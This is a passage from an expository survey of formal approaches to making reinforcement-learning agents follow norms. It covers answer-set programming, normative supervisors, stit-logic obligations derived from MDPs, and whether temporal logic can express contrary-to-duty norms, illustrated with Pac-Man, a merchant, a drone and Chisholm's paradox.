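Answer-set programming can also handle exceptions, as defeasible deontic logic does. A programmer describes a problem with logical rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. A rule may depend on the absence of evidence, as in "if it is a bird and nothing shows that it cannot fly, it flies". The programmer can also add weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at the next.

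*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) tests this on puzzles that standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system of obligation, cannot resolve. In that system, if p implies q, then an obligation to do p implies an obligation to do q. This leads to Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which you can apparently meet by burning it. In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so it treats the conflict as a contradiction, from which it derives that everything is obligatory.

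In the encoding's common core, the solver guesses for each action whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules exclude any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. At level 1, each obligation or prohibition adds a one-point penalty, so the solver avoids deriving unnecessary ones. The programmer adds each norm as a weak constraint at a higher level, with a penalty for not deriving it.

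In Plato's dilemma, failing to derive the duty to help the child adds one penalty point at level 3, and failing to derive the duty to meet the friend adds one at level 2. A hard rule prevents the parent from doing both. In the only remaining answer set, the parent helps the child. In the letter example, no answer set contains an obligation to burn the letter. Weights can also represent duties that add up. If three small duties together matter as much as one large one, each small duty gets weight k and the large one gets 3k, all at the same level.

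The fence puzzle combines a contrary-to-duty obligation with an exception. A cottage must have no fence, any fence it does have must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Standard deontic logic fails because a white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white one implies a duty to have one. Hatschka and colleagues switch off both the prohibition and the duty about colour when the cottage is by the sea. An existing fence inland must still be white. But since the core excludes doing what is forbidden, the solver has to drop the prohibition when there is a fence inland, and the violation appears as a penalty. Defeasible deontic logic can instead derive both the prohibition and the fence.

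Hatschka and colleagues also used their encoding to filter Pac-Man's actions. They report performance comparable to the normative supervisor's, with ethically preferable results.

Answer-set programming can also repair a trained policy when a new norm is added. Adam and Eiter presented a method at the AAAI conference in 2025 in which a solver computes a "policy fix", the smallest change to the policy that deals with the violation of the norm. If a new norm closed only the second dangerous area on the ore road, a fix might send the merchant round that area and back to its usual route without retraining. To plan such a detour, a solver needs a model of where each action leads, which the supervisor does not need.

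### The case for a reasoner, and its costs

Supporters of this approach point out that real norms belong to systems. A traffic code contains exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, definitions, and instructions for what to do after an offence, and the meaning of one rule may depend on several others. A reasoner represents each of these directly. Neufeld and colleagues also argue that temporal logic cannot represent them, a claim examined later. They treat legal and moral norms alike because, on their view, the two differ in origin but not in what follows from them.

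A derivation also serves as an explanation. If someone asks why Pac-Man did not go north, the supervisor can list the facts and rules that forbade it, while a table of Q-values contains only numbers. People can also edit the norms directly. Changing vegan Pac-Man into vegetarian Pac-Man required removing one rule, and the supervisor enforced the result without retraining the agent. Both advantages shrink when the supervisor is used only to train the agent, because the trained agent retains the learned Q-values but not the reasons behind them. Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever such an agent commits a violation, to reconstruct what happened.

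The main practical drawback is that the agent must call the prover at every step. SPINdle needs time proportional to the size of the theory, and in vegan Pac-Man, with rarely more than 50 rules, it took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at worst. Finding the lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. A car in traffic would have to process many more facts and rules in less time. Someone also has to write the constitutive norms that connect "eat" or "benevolent" with the agent's movements, and a gap in them can go unnoticed until it affects what the agent does, as the accident with the power pellet showed.

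The supervisor also does not look far ahead. If the merchant's best policy is to take the ore road, the supervisor will let it set out and stop it only at the edge of the first dangerous area, perhaps too late for it to reach the market by the long road. Normative training helps with the prohibition, but Neufeld acknowledges that this logic cannot accommodate obligations that extend over time. The prover cannot derive at noon that the merchant ought to be on its way to the market, although it can establish at sunset that the merchant is not there.

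## The view that obligations follow from the agent's best choices: ought-to-be and ought-to-do

"The door ought to be closed" is an ought-to-be. It evaluates a state of affairs and can be true when nobody is near the door. "The robot ought to close the door" is an ought-to-do, which binds an agent. Methods based on budgets, shields, formulas and rulebooks start from norms that someone has written down, and most of them leave this distinction to the choice of labels. Logicians of agency treat the distinction as central, and they derive the agent's obligations from a ranking of outcomes instead of starting with written norms.

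### The gambling problem

An old proposal, associated with the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, reduces ought-to-do to ought-to-be. "The robot ought to close the door" then means "it ought to be that the robot closes the door", which is true exactly when the robot closes the door in all of the best possible outcomes. The proposal is simple because it needs only one kind of "ought".

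John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) contains the best-known counterexample. Someone with 5 dollars can gamble the money or keep it. Gambling yields either 10 dollars or nothing, and the gambler can't influence which. The person gambles in the best outcome, the one worth 10 dollars, so it ought to be that the person gambles. According to the reduction, the person therefore ought to gamble.

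That doesn't follow, because she can choose to gamble but can't choose to win, and gambling may leave her with nothing. "If only she gambled and won" makes sense as a wish but is useless as advice. An account of what an agent ought to do has to compare the options it can choose, and each option usually has more than one possible outcome.

### Moments, histories and choices

Horty's own account uses stit logic, short for "sees to it that", in which time is a tree that branches towards the future. Each branching point is a moment, and each complete path through the tree is a history, one way for everything to turn out. At any moment the agent has a set of choices. A choice is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made it, and every history through the moment belongs to exactly one choice. When several agents act at once, every combination of their choices must be possible,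 so no agent can take an option away from another at the same moment.

The formula [α stit: A] means that agent α sees to it that A. It is true if A holds in every history that α's choice leaves open. A gambler who wins has not seen to it that she wins, because her choice also left open a history in which she lost. If she refrains, she sees to it that she keeps her 5 dollars. By this definition she also sees to it that the sun sets, because it sets in every history her choice leaves open. A stricter "deliberative" operator, [α dstit: A], excludes such cases by also requiring that A be false in some history that was still possible at that moment.

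To derive obligations, Horty gives each history a value and compares choices by dominance. Choice K′ is at least as good as choice K if, whatever the other agents do at the same time, every history that K leaves open is worth no more than any history that K′ leaves open. A choice is optimal if no other choice is strictly better. Then

O[α stit: A] is true if every optimal choice of α guarantees A

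For the gambler, gambling has possible values of 10 and 0, while refraining always has a value of 5. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal. One guarantees that she gambles and the other guarantees that she refrains, so she has no obligation to do either. This answer can be reached without knowing the probabilities, but it also ignores them when they are known, so she would have no obligation to gamble even if she won 999 times in 1,000.

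### Injuring and allowing injury

The difference between the two oughts also matters when designers write norms as temporal formulas. Suppose a designer is writing a robot's norm about injury to a person. The designer can put the norm on state labels, as □¬injured, which is true as long as the person is unhurt, or on action labels, as □¬strike. The designer can also use the stit operator and require that the robot never deliberately see to it that the person is injured. Who counts as at fault depends on which version the designer chooses.

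| What happens | □¬injured | □¬strike | □¬[robot dstit: injured] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot strikes the person | violation | violation | violation |
| The robot stands still while a cart rolls into the person, though it could certainly have stopped the cart | violation | no violation | violation |
| Another machine strikes the person, and the robot could not have prevented it | violation | no violation | no violation |

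The norm on states is an ought-to-be. It makes the robot responsible for whatever others do to the person, so a robot that takes a penalty for each violation has reason to follow people around and protect them. The norm on actions forbids the robot from injuring the person but not from letting the person be injured. The merchant's prohibition has the same ambiguity. If bandits move at night into the field where the merchant is camping, the label "at danger" becomes true and □¬at danger becomes false, although the merchant has not entered a dangerous area.

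The stit version comes closest to ordinary judgments about the cart, but only because standing still guarantees the injury in that case. If the person might jump aside, a robot that stands still has not seen to it that the person is injured. Likewise, a robot that fires a gun with a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing has not seen to it that anyone is hurt.

### Driving rules in Horty's logic

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) used Horty's logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division for self-driving cars. Mobileye claims that traffic would have no accidents if every car followed the rules.

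The first example is a car behind a slower one. Every history in which it stays in its lane is better than every history in which it overtakes, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. The car therefore ought to stay in its lane. If it overtakes anyway, the best histories from that moment on are those in which it returns to its lane, so it now ought to return. This contrary-to-duty obligation follows from the ranking of histories, whereas in the other approaches someone has to supply it as a separate formula or rule.

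The same derivation produces duties that nobody intended. If staying in the lane happens to determine the motor's energy consumption, the car ought to see to that level of consumption too. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because that consumption is necessary for the best outcome.

They then turn to the rules themselves. "Do not hit someone from behind" becomes O[car stit: ¬hit]. If a collision is unavoidable, no choice guarantees ¬hit, and engineers can't build a controller that meets the rule. The proposed repair is

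O[car stit: ¬[car dstit: hit]]

so the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing the collision. Once the collision is certain whatever the car does, it can't deliberately cause it, and the duty is trivially met. The repair is meant for a car that got into trouble through no fault of its own, but the formula doesn't mention fault. It also excuses a car that drove too fast a minute earlier, unless driving too fast already guaranteed the collision.

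Suppose the rule that cars must not take the right of way means that a car may cross only if everyone else has given way. If a car slides into the crossing on a wet road, it can no longer keep the rule by staying out. The logic then implies that it must see to it that everyone else gives way, which it can't control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the rule with two norms. The cars as a group must give the right of way to someone, and each car must stay out until it has been given the right of way. The second norm seems open to the same objection, because a sliding car still can't grant itself the right of way.

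Their sharpest criticism concerns accidents between two other cars, for which the Mobileye rules hold a car blameless. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so if a car may fail to refrain from facilitating such an accident, it may facilitate it. The logical step is sound, but the argument assumes that a car which facilitates an accident sees to it that the accident happens. A sudden lane change may startle another driver without guaranteeing a crash, and in stit logic the other driver still has choices.

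The paper gives an algorithm for checking whether a model of the car has a given obligation, but it reports no experiments. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula.

### From trees to Markov decision processes

Dominance provides little basis for ranking an agent's choices in an uncertain world, where almost any action might turn out well or badly. Expected act utilitarianism, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022, therefore ranks choices by expected value. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) develops it for agents that follow a policy.

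An MDP turns into a stit tree if one writes out everything that can happen from the starting state. Each visit to a state is a moment, each available action is a choice, and the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards. The quality of a choice K at moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the moments m′ to which K may lead, and the maximum over the choices K′ available there. The optimal choices are then exactly the optimal actions of the MDP. An agent ought to see to it that A if all of them guarantee A. The gambler now gets a definite answer. If she wins with probability 0.6, gambling is worth 6 and she ought to gamble. At 0.4 it is worth 4 and she ought to refrain.

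Few actions in an MDP guarantee anything, so A is usually a statement about probabilities, written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, Pr≥0.75(□¬at playground) is true if the agent has a probability of at least 0.75 of never flying over the playground. The gunman also loses his excuse, because firing the gun guarantees a 0.99 probability of injury.

An agent's best first action may guarantee little by itself, because the result depends on what the agent does next. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent chooses between an action worth 7.5 and an action that leads to a second choice, between an option worth 10, which brings about A, and an option worth 6.8, which doesn't. The agent should clearly aim for the option worth 10, but its first action doesn't guarantee A, so it has no obligation to bring about A. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic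 obligation, which holds if A is true in every history that can occur while the agent follows an optimal policy to the end. A merchant needs this kind of obligation for any journey, because setting out doesn't guarantee reaching the destination.

### Checking what a trained agent ought to do

The 2024 algorithm checks whether an agent has a given strategic obligation in three steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy for the MDP.
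2. Delete every action that the policy doesn't take, which leaves a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no decisions.
3. Use Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, to test whether the chain satisfies the formula.

The definition requires every optimal policy to satisfy the formula, but the program keeps only one, which can change the answer when several are optimal. For example, with a penalty of 4 for each of its two violations, the merchant was indifferent between the long and the short road. By the definition, it had no obligation either to avoid danger or to enter it. The program would report one of these obligations, depending on how it broke the tie. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this a simplification and say that the algorithm could check every optimal policy instead.

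They tested its speed on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each and over 3 million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. Checking whether the agent had any policy that satisfied the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, because the program then had to search the full model. The formulas were about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, so the test shows that the method can handle a fairly large model but provides no evidence about norms.

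### Repairing a policy

If the optimal policy doesn't satisfy the formula, the designer can change the policy. In the example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in another direction. The drone earns 10 points for each step at the hospital and loses 1 point for each step anywhere else. The shortest route passes a playground, which the drone should avoid with probability at least 0.75. The safer route is almost twice as long.

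Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compute how a small change in the probability of each action would affect the drone's expected utility and its chance of avoiding the playground. They then adjust the policy step by step, using one of two methods. The first averages the direction that increases utility and the direction that increases the chance of avoidance. The second alternates between them, improving the chance of avoidance when that chance is below 0.75 and utility when it is above 0.75.

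| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Average of both directions | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method earns more because it uses up the permitted risk, much as the merchant used up its budget. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish their problem from a constrained MDP because they don't discount the probability of reaching the playground. The difference is small because a designer can also write this probability as an undiscounted cost of 1 on the drone's first visit.

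A harder test used 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells whose rewards the agent had to discover. Each grid had ten coins worth 5 points, and the agent had to avoid all of them with probability above 0.75. A shield blocked forbidden moves during training. The average probability of compliance without the shield rose towards 0.75 but levelled off below it. When the agent relied on the shield and adjusted its policy only for utility, that probability fell below 0.2. Könighofer and colleagues had found the same weakness in Snake.

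The drone example also revealed a problem with memory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas let the drone fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint for inspection. Avoiding the playground was worth almost 120, while visiting the checkpoint was worth less than 40, because a policy that depends only on the current position can't switch to the short route after the inspection. A product MDP would solve this. The formula is also weaker than the permission it is supposed to express. It requires a likely visit to the checkpoint only if the probability of flying over the playground is at least 0.75, so a drone that flew over it on 74% of its trips could skip the inspection every time.

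To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, they gave the checkpoint a high reward, so the drone ought to go there next with probability at least 0.7. They then forced the drone off course and checked its obligations from the new position. It now ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, to try again. The method finds such duties easily because an optimal policy also covers states the agent should never have reached. But the drone returns only because that is the best way to earn the reward. It would have a duty to apologise or compensate only if the designer had made those actions valuable.

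### The merchant's duty to enter danger

If revenue is the merchant's utility, the ore road is its only optimal choice, and everything that road guarantees is obligatory. The merchant ought to enter two dangerous areas, to arrive before sunset with probability at least 0.9, and to be late with probability at least 0.1. If it takes the long road to obey the prohibition, it violates an obligation. A merchant that plans perfectly can never do wrong, because its obligations are whatever its best policy ensures.

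One reply is that such a result is a useful diagnosis. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote in 2020 that a system's designer has to give it the right obligations, and a control engineer then has to make it meet them. If a program reports a duty to enter danger, the designer learns that revenue is the wrong utility function. This is a good reason to run the check, but it doesn't explain the repaired drone. The drone's reward never changed, so by the definition it still ought to fly the short route, and the repair made it violate that obligation.

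*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates two utilities. The explicit reward R describes the agent's mission, such as earning revenue. An implicit deontic reward R_d determines what the agent ought to do. The agent should maximise R among the policies that maximise R_d. This is a lexicographic ordering, so no amount of revenue can make up for a worse deontic score.

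The table shows what this does for the merchant if R_d consists of penalties for dangerous entries and for lateness.

| Penalty per entry | Penalty for lateness | Long road | Short road | Ore road | Staying home | What the merchant ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | avoid danger |
| 5 | 8 | −4 | −5 | −10.8 | −8 | take the long road |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | −3 | −6.8 | −8 | take the short road |

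In the top row, the long road and staying home are equally good, and both guarantee that the merchant avoids danger. Revenue breaks the tie in favour of the long road. With penalties of 5 and 8, a merchant with a restraining bolt took the short road because it earned more there. Here the merchant takes the long road, because revenue is no longer weighed against the penalties. The ore road is never the best choice, because the short road has fewer entries and a lower risk of lateness.

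The answer therefore works, but only if the utility function's best policies are exactly the ones that comply. To write such a function, the designer must already know what compliance is and how the norms rank against each other. The penalties in the table are the same kind of weights that a restraining bolt needs, and they likewise determine which norm gives way.

Makarova and Abbas largely concede this. They suspect that for some obligations, no reward given at each step yields the right optimal policies, as other researchers have shown for LTL. A designer would then have to assign values to whole histories using a formal criterion for which histories are acceptable, but the obligation was supposed to provide that criterion. They admit that this circularity seems to make the deontic utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of stit logic that obligations come from utilities. In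 practice they never construct R_d, and instead take the formula as given and treat it as a constraint on the policy.

Other logicians drop utilities but keep the analysis of agency. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) marks at least one of the actions open to an agent at each moment as allowed. The agent ought to see to it that A if every allowed action guarantees A. The merchant has a duty to avoid danger if the allowed actions are taking the long road and staying home. This is simpler than inventing a utility function, but it assumes that someone, such as a legislator, has decided which actions to allow.

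### Searching for the best compliant policy

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies a formula such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85". It goes through the states one by one, considers only the actions that keep the probability of success high enough, and switches to the one with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current action. It stops when no single switch of this kind improves the policy.

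The result can be far from the best policy. On a four-state MDP, the algorithm raised the value of the starting state from 69.98 to the optimum of 71.05. But on a six-state MDP, in which a robot moves around a grid, it stopped at 26.03 when the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it avoid getting stuck at such policies, but for the formula with the hazard, even the best setting found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Both models are small enough that the researchers could find the best policy by trying every policy, and they report no tests on larger models.

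The safety check also seems to have a gap, because it tests whether the probability of success from the current state meets the limit, while the constraint is about the probability from the start. Suppose the merchant must reach the market on time with probability at least 0.4. It has a 0.5 chance of reaching a crossroads early enough, and otherwise it cannot get to the market on time. From the crossroads, a direct road always gets it there on time, and a more profitable road does so with probability 0.4. The check allows the profitable road because 0.4 meets the limit, but the merchant's chance from home then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The published proof that every update respects the constraint does not appear to account for such cases.

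The algorithm searches only policies without randomness, so it can't find the coin toss that the merchant's two budgets required. The drone's method could find it, because that method adjusts the probabilities of actions.

### Ought implies can

An agent that can't comply raises the question of whether it has an obligation at all. "Ought implies can" is an old principle that says it doesn't, but philosophers disagree about "can". Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings. Eight of them put a condition on any obligation to bring about p:

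| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | the agent has no obligation to bring about not-p |
| Actual possibility | p can still come true |
| Ability | some choice of the agent guarantees p |
| Violability | p can still turn out false |
| Refrainability | the agent can see to it that it doesn't see to p |
| Opportunity | p can still turn out either way |
| Ability and opportunity | some choice guarantees p, and p can still turn out false |
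| Control | one choice guarantees p and another guarantees not-p |

The remaining two are weaker and require only that p ought to be possible, or that the agent ought to be able to bring it about.

Horty's logic implies the ability reading, because an agent always has at least one optimal choice and that choice guarantees whatever is obligatory. The merchant can avoid danger and can arrive on time, but no choice guarantees both. In Horty's logic two obligations always combine into an obligation to do both things, so the merchant can't have both duties. One of them is absent rather than violated, so an agent that logs its violations would have nothing to record. Adding probabilities relaxes this restriction a little. The merchant can then have a duty to avoid danger together with a duty to be on time with probability at least 0.5, because the long road guarantees both.

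The ability reading also allows obligations that the agent can't fail to meet. On this reading, the merchant ought to see to it that the sun sets, since every optimal choice guarantees it. Excluding such cases requires adding that p can still turn out false, as the reading with ability and opportunity does. That reading also fits the difference between a norm and a physical limit. Control is more demanding, and would rule out a duty to keep a patient alive if the doctor could certainly save the patient but couldn't ensure that the patient died.

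### Obligations under uncertain belief

An agent may also have the right option available without knowing which one it is. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) discusses an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach but deadly after a meal. Because of a mistake in the patient's chart, she doesn't learn that the patient has just eaten, so she gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. The values are as follows.

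| | Patient has not eaten | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen distinguish three kinds of obligation. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has in fact eaten. Her knowledge gives her no obligation either way, since she can't rule out a full stomach or an empty one, and neither action is better in both cases. Her obligation given her beliefs depends on p, the probability she assigns to an empty stomach. Giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 2p − 1, so she ought to give it whenever p is above one half. They see the fact that she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs as a good reason to excuse her.

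Knowledge-based and belief-based obligations can conflict. In a variant, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has not eaten, and both are worth 0 otherwise. Giving is never worse, so the knowledge-based obligation is to give. The belief-based obligation can still be to withhold, because the expected values treat the doctor's own action as evidence about the patient. If she thinks an empty stomach is more than twice as likely when she withholds as when she gives, withholding has the higher expected value. This looks like a defect, since her choice has no effect on whether the patient has eaten.

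A planning agent is in the doctor's position whenever its transition probabilities are wrong. If a merchant has learned that a road is safe and bandits have since moved there, its model still produces a duty to take that road. The obligations a program derives from a learned model are therefore closer to the belief-based kind, and whether they are right depends on the model's accuracy.

Belief also changes what "can" requires. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that an agent with a belief-based obligation must be able to fulfil it knowingly. Suppose the merchant has to leave home by one of two roads and doesn't know which one bandits occupy. One of its choices guarantees its safety, so the ability reading permits an objective duty to avoid the bandits. But the merchant can't knowingly avoid them, so it has no belief-based duty to do so.

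## Can temporal logic express what a norm says?

Neufeld and colleagues defend their reasoner partly by claiming that temporal logic cannot represent a system of norms. Yet their own restraining bolt states norms as temporal formulas, and the merchant agents it controls behave well. The two positions are compatible only if "represent" has more than one meaning. The dispute goes back to a 1963 puzzle about what people ought to do once they have done something wrong.

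### Chisholm's puzzle

Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones in four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives in roughly this form:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent. Jones has failed in one duty, and he can still avoid making things worse by not raising false hopes. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the natural translation into standard deontic logic is

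O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t), ¬g

In this logic, if g and g → t are both obligatory, so is t. The first two formulas therefore imply O(t), and the last two imply O(¬t). Standard deontic logic treats this conflict as a contradiction.

Writing both conditionals in the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant. If the duty to tell is g → O(t), it follows from ¬g alone, because a conditional with a false condition is true. If the duty to keep quiet is O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g). In English, none of the sentences follows from the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports that in many systems the translated sentences either contradict each other or fail some other plausible condition, such as independence.

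Some logicians respond by giving each duty a time. Jones ought to go until it is too late, and from then on he ought to keep quiet. Adding times doesn't help with Forrester's "gentle murder" puzzle, in which killing is forbidden but anyone who does kill ought to do it gently. A gentle killing is still a killing, so the two norms apply at the same moment.

Some approaches let facts or other norms switch off a duty. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that can be preempted, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations its rules produce to be consistent with the facts. With such approaches, a duty may disappear at the moment someone breaks it, leaving no violation to record.

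### A company that breaks the Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used a related puzzle to argue that LTL might be unsuitable for checking compliance. He invented a Privacy Act with three provisions:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Anyone who has collected it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before looking at it.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden to anyone who is not permitted to collect personal information.

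If a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread, the destruction excuses the illegal collection of the personal information. But the company was never permitted to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and the Act provides no defence for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

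He then translated the Act into LTL. In deontic logic, "permitted" means "not obligatory not to", and in LTL, "eventually" means "not always not". If □ stands for obligation, ◇ therefore seems the natural choice for permission. The result is four formulas:

¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)

order → ◇personal

□¬personal → □¬medical

◇personal → ◇medical

The operator ⊗ is Governatori's own. The first formula is true of a company without a court order if the company never collects personal information, or if it collects some and destroys it at that moment or later.

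All four formulas are true of the company's conduct, so this translation classifies it as compliant. The mistake comes from the third formula, which is supposed to mean that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. As written, it forbids collecting medical information only if the company *never collects* personal information. The company did collect some, and that illegal act removed the prohibition on collecting medical information. The translation can also be too strict. If a company obtains a court order and decides not to use it, the second formula is false and the company counts as breaking the law.

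### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen", so formulas that equate the two are bound to give wrong verdicts. They describe the possible courses of conduct directly instead:

| Conduct | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant (violated, but made good) | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
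| In violation | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed))) |

Every course of conduct satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's conduct satisfies the last one, because it collected medical information without a court order. The same three researchers repeat the argument in a survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), where they complain that people now often cite Governatori's paper as a reason not to use temporal logic for norms at all.

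They do answer his objection about the verdicts. He had already partly conceded this, writing that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, and that someone could work out which courses of conduct are legal and write formulas to match. He considered such formulas useless because a system will always pass a test against formulas derived from its own legal behaviour, and because people have to do the legal reasoning before they can write them.

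The first reason doesn't apply to the formulas in the table, which come from the Act and which the company doesn't satisfy. The second does, because the provision on medical information refers to a permission, whereas the formulas refer to a court order. Alechina and colleagues had to work out for themselves that the two are equivalent under this Act.

### Why the merchant needs two formulas

Give the merchant the pacifist's fallback duty to unload its goods if bandits attack it in a dangerous area. Joined with the prohibition on danger, this gives

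□¬at danger ∧ □((at danger ∧ attacked) → unload)

Bandits now attack the merchant on the short road, where it is carrying goods worth 6. Entering the road has already made the formula permanently false, so unloading and fighting both have zero probability of satisfying it. A planner that maximises this probability and breaks ties by revenue will therefore have the merchant fight.

The designer could drop the prohibition and keep only the part about unloading. The merchant then unloads when attacked but has no reason to avoid danger.

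Neufeld's thesis *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), which includes an analysis published with Bartocci and Ciabattoni in 2022, proves that these results hold generally. If a formula requires full compliance, adding a contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't change it. If the formula also allows violations that the agent has compensated for, the original norm has no effect, provided it doesn't interact with other norms. Neufeld calculates that in the full merchant game, the strict formula confines the merchant to the area around its home, while the lenient one sends it through both dangerous areas.

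The lenient reading suits the Privacy Act, which treats destroying the information as a defence, but not gentle murder, because killing gently does not make killing acceptable. Hatschka and colleagues likewise argue that the cottage fence rule should not be read as "There may be a fence if it is white", because a white fence is still undesirable, though better than a fence of another colour.

The merchant's conduct can be good (it stays out of danger), worse (it enters and unloads when attacked) or worst (it enters and keeps its goods). A single formula can only sort trips into two classes, true and false. The restraining bolt from Neufeld and colleagues avoids this by penalising each violation separately:

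◇at danger, with a penalty of 5

◇(at danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload), with a penalty of 8

On the short road, the merchant has already lost 5 for entering. If it can keep its goods by fighting, it loses 6 in revenue by unloading and 8 in penalties by fighting, so it unloads. With a load of ore worth 10, it would fight. The formulas correctly identify the violation in both cases, but the penalty is too small to prevent it in the second.

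The same method works for Jones:

| What Jones does | Fails to help | Goes without telling | Tells but doesn't go | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | no | no | no | 0 |
| Goes without telling | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Stays and keeps quiet | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Stays but tells | yes | no | yes | 2 |

There is no contradiction, because none of the formulas states that Jones ought to tell his neighbours anything. If the penalties are equal, a planner that can still go will go and tell, while one whose car has broken down will stay and keep quiet. This matches common sense about Jones, but the method only counts violations of norms that someone has already turned into formulas, and never derives an obligation itself.

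### Turning a rulebook into formulas

Neufeld distinguishes two ways of representing a norm. An explicit representation would be a formula that means "p is obligatory when q". An implicit representation only describes the conduct that complies with the norm.

Neufeld argues that LTL cannot represent obligations explicitly. Suppose an LTL formula meant "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly those trips that comply. Its negation should mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trip complies with it, and the negation would be true of every trip. The formula and its negation would then both be true of any trip that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

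The argument doesn't depend on time, and it applies to any logic with ordinary negation in which a formula is supposed to be true exactly when someone complies. It shows that compliance differs from truth, not that LTL has a special weakness. It also doesn't affect the work of Alechina and colleagues, who never claim that their formulas mean "it is obligatory that".

For implicit representation, Neufeld gives an algorithm. It goes through every combination of facts that might label a state and has a prover for defeasible deontic logic work out what is obligatory in each. It then writes an LTL formula that forbids every combination in which an obligation goes unmet. Take the rulebook in which dangerous areas are forbidden, an escort is an exception, and an armed guard counts as an escort. The relevant facts are "at danger" and "armed guard", and only one of their four combinations is bad:

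□¬(at danger ∧ ¬armed guard)

This formula encodes both the exception and the definition of an escort, although LTL has no special notation for either. It no longer shows why a guard makes a difference. Neufeld regards this as a loss of transparency, since someone investigating a violation would want to know which norm was involved.

As with the normative filter, the number of combinations doubles with each fact the norms mention. At the prover's average speed in Pac-Man, a rulebook with 20 relevant facts would take about 19 minutes, and one with 40 would take about 38 years. The program has to run only once before training, and again whenever the rulebook changes.

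The algorithm also uses only facts about states, so it has to describe actions by their effects. In one test rulebook, "extract wood" becomes a move from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. A ban on extracting wood then also stops the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has wood. Labels that can mention actions, as in the normative restraining bolt, avoid this problem.

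### Permissions

If "permitted" only means "not forbidden", a planner doesn't need a formula for it, because the agent has nothing to comply with. LTL couldn't express it anyway, because an LTL formula describes a single course of events, which shows whether the merchant enters a dangerous area but not whether it *may*.

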